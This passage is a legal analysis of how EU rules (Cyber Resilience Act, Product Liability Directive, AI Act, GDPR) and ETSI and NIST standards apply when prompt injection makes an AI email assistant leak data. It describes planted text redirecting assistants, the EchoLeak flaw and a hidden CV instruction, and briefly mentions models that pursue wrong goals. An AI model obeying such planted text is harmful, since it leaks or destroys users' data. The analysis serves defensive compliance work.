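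The European Commission published guidance on the Act in July 2026. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the Commission accepts that nobody can eliminate cybersecurity risk entirely. But if the available measures can't adequately address a risk, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. The manufacturer also can't base the acceptable level of risk on its own costs or commercial strategy. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

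### The Cyber Resilience Act's definition

The Act defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. NVIDIA objects to CVE identifiers for models on the grounds that susceptibility is a statistical property. That objection would be hard to use under the Act, because the definition includes susceptibility and covers the whole product. The definition also applies whether or not a fix exists.

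Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. After that, if the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that the requirement applies, a product must have no known *exploitable* vulnerabilities when it is placed on the market. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it in practical conditions. Every maker of an AI assistant knows about prompt injection, so a very strict reading could keep all AI assistants off the market. Under a more workable reading, the model's susceptibility is no longer exploitable for data theft if the application leaves an attacker no way to get the data out.

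Several other requirements resemble the application controls that reduce leaks. Products must have secure default settings, protect the confidentiality of data, process only the data they need, limit the ways an attacker can reach them, and reduce the impact of an incident. They must also record relevant internal activity and let the user opt out of this recording.

The Act will also make some voluntary disclosure practices compulsory. Manufacturers will have to fix vulnerabilities without delay and publish a description of each, including its severity, once an update is available. In justified cases, they may postpone publication until users have had a chance to install the update. They will also need a disclosure policy and a contact point that doesn't rely only on automated tools. Piao and colleagues found many AI vendors without a reporting channel. Those that sell products covered by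 the Act will have to open one.

In the accounting firm's case, the software company is the manufacturer, because it sells the assistant under its own name. It must take care that components from other companies don't compromise the product's security. If it finds a vulnerability in a component, such as the model, it must both report it to the component's maker and deal with it in its own product. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, another law firm's summary of the guidance, adds that the manufacturer needn't notify the component's maker if it can confirm that the maker already knows about the vulnerability.

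### The duty to report attacks

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had one duty under the Act, which is to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an attack, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report within two weeks of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform the affected users.

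This duty covers products sold before the Act's other rules take effect, including those the manufacturer no longer supports. It falls on manufacturers, so the accounting firm would have nothing to report under this law. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre describes the duty too broadly in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* when it says that "all entities must now report".

Most of the leaks published by researchers wouldn't trigger the duty either. It applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited the vulnerability without the system owner's permission, and the Act's recitals exclude discoveries made through good-faith research. Microsoft knew of no exploitation of EchoLeak, for example, so it would not have had to report the flaw even if the duty had existed in 2025 and covered Copilot. The public will therefore still depend on vendors and researchers to disclose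 flaws that nobody has yet used in an attack.

A safety label could still cause a manufacturer to miss the deadline. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), a manufacturer becomes aware when an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* warns that this knowledge can come from a customer complaint or a media report. If a customer reports stolen mail through a feedback button and the complaint goes only to the people who train the model, nobody may realise that a 24-hour deadline applies. ENISA's reporting platform opened without a field for when the manufacturer learned of an exploited vulnerability, so manufacturers need their own records to prove they reported on time.

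### Installed apps and browser services

The CVE rules treat cloud services like other products, but the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Act covers browser extensions and apps installed on a phone, but generally not web applications used only through a browser. If the same assistant leaked two users' data in the same way, the Act might apply only to the case of the user who had installed the app.

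The Act does cover some of the servers behind an installed app. cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* gives the guidance's test, which has three parts:

- The processing happens at a distance from the product.
- The product couldn't perform one of its functions without it.
- The manufacturer designed and developed the software, or somebody else did so under its responsibility.

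If the accounting firm's employees install the assistant, the software company's own servers would probably meet this test, but the model developer's probably wouldn't, because the developer built the model independently and rents it to many customers. It is less clear whether a rented model counts as a "component" that the software company must check. Either way, the software company remains responsible for what its own software does with the model's output.

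Cloud providers that the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover still have security duties under another EU law, NIS2 (Directive 2022/2555), if they are at least medium-sized. NIS2 regulates how an organisation manages its security risks, whereas the Act sets requirements for each product.

An update may bring an older installed assistant under the full Act. Products already on the market by 11 December 2027 have to meet its security requirements only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date. A security update usually isn't a substantial modification, but an update of any size can be one if it adds outside connections or changes where data flows, and the change wasn't foreseen in the original risk assessment. Adding a mailbox connector could therefore qualify. Replacing the model with one that is easier to hijack could too, because changes in the likelihood of an attack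 are also a factor under the guidance.

### Who pays for the damage?

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, lets people claim compensation for damage caused by a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. It counts software as a product, whether or not the user installs it. After a correction published in May 2026, the Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. EU countries have until 9 December to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

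"Safety" in the Directive includes security. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements" into account. They must also consider the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it, which is relevant to an assistant that becomes more dangerous with each connector. However, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a newer model's greater resistance wouldn't by itself prove that an older assistant was defective.

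Several of the defences that a vendor might raise after an injection attack would do little against a valid claim:

- **"An attacker did it."** A third party's actions don't reduce the vendor's liability if a defect also caused the damage.
- **"The user accepted our terms."** A contract can't exclude or limit liability to the injured person. A court may reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, and a clear warning could help to prove that. It would be harder to blame someone for failing to notice invisible text.
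- **"Nobody can fix prompt injection."** The Directive has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It doesn't mention defects that everybody knows about but can't fully remove.
- **"The model was at fault."** The software company is liable for a defective component that it built into its product. The model developer may be liable as well, unless it proves that the defect came from the product's design or from the software company's instructions.

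Under the last rule, if the companies behind the model and the application are both liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. The company that pays can then try to recover a share from the other, so NVIDIA's question about whether the model or the application has the flaw becomes a dispute between the two companies.

The Directive also makes it easier to prove a claim about a complex product. A court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, which might include logs. It must presume the product was defective if the vendor refuses, or if the product didn't meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage. The vendor may rebut either presumption.

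These rules may not help the victim of a leak, though, because the Directive covers only death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. Someone may have a claim if planted text makes an assistant delete their family photographs. If the assistant instead sends copies to a stranger, the originals are intact, and the Directive doesn't list loss of confidentiality as a type of damage. The victim might still claim for a medically recognised psychological injury caused by the leak.

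The accounting firm couldn't claim under the Directive, because only natural persons can. Whether it could recover its losses would depend on its contract with the software company and on national law. For business customers, the product terms can therefore decide who pays, so they are worth negotiating before anyone connects a mailbox. The client whose tax records leaked could also rely on data protection law, which the Directive leaves unchanged.

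### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. High-risk systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An ordinary email assistant usually isn't high-risk, but a tool that ranks job applicants can be. The Act may therefore apply to David C's example of a hidden instruction in a CV, even though that attack leaks nothing.

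The AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change how they behave. If a system also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, its risk assessment under that law should consider such attempts and AI-specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks. It doesn't name prompt injection, but planting text to redirect an assistant fits its description of these attacks well. A high-risk system shown to meet the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

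These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. For stand-alone high-risk systems, they now start on 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. That is nine days before the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full. For high-risk AI embedded in other regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association.

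Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have been required to test them against adversaries, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from cyberattack. The protection requirement seems meant mainly to stop people from stealing or tampering with the model. The testing requirement is more relevant to prompt injection, but a developer can test thoroughly and still supply a model that leaks email through somebody else's badly designed application.

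### ETSI and NIST

Technical standards give companies more practical instructions than these laws do. David C bases his advice on TS 104 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI from the European standards body ETSI, which has since issued a successor, EN 304 223. The standard divides duties between the developers of an AI system and the organisations that operate it, rather than making a single party responsible. David C advises developers to learn first that injection is a distinct class of vulnerability, then to design the system so that ordinary software limits what the model can do. They should also add measures that make attacks harder and monitor the system in use.

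A company can follow the ETSI standard and still break the law. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a product is presumed to comply only if it follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission had cited none for this Act when it published its guidance in July 2026.

In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST asked the public for information on how to secure AI agents. Its request covered both indirect prompt injection and models that damage security by pursuing the wrong goals without an attacker. NIST thus included some model safety failures in its security work, so a company that follows that work would have little reason to send reports of the two problems to separate teams.

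### Where the label changes a duty

A vendor cannot avoid a duty under any of these EU laws by calling a problem a "safety" issue. Some duties do depend on whether an attacker was involved, but that is a question of fact. The table compares the stranger's email with a case in which an assistant attaches a confidential file to the wrong message, an error no outsider could have caused.

| Rule | Leak caused by a stranger's email | Leak caused by the model's mistake |
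|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, exploited vulnerabilities | The manufacturer must report it once it has reliable evidence of the attack | No report |
| Cyber Resilience Act, severe incidents | Possibly reportable | Possibly reportable |
| Product Liability Directive | No claim for the copied data alone | No claim for the copied data alone |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Cybersecurity duties apply | Accuracy and robustness duties apply |
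| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A personal data breach, if the mail contains personal data | Usually a personal data breach too |

The entries for severe incidents are uncertain because the Cyber Resilience Act describes these incidents in two ways. Its articles include incidents that harm a product's ability to protect sensitive data. The manufacturer must also state whether it suspects a malicious act, which implies that some incidents have other causes. But a recital describes severe incidents more narrowly, as those that affect the manufacturer's own development, production or maintenance processes, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into an update. Neither of the two leaks would fit that description.

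The GDPR is the law most likely to apply to leaked mail. Its definition of a breach covers both accidental and unlawful disclosure, so whether the leak is called a security flaw or a safety failure matters least under this law. The accounting firm decides why it processes its clients' records, so it would normally have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about the leak, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk. The software company processes the records on the firm's behalf and must tell it about a breach without undue delay. If the software company only files the leak as an example for future training and tells nobody, the accounting firm can't notify the authority or warn the client.
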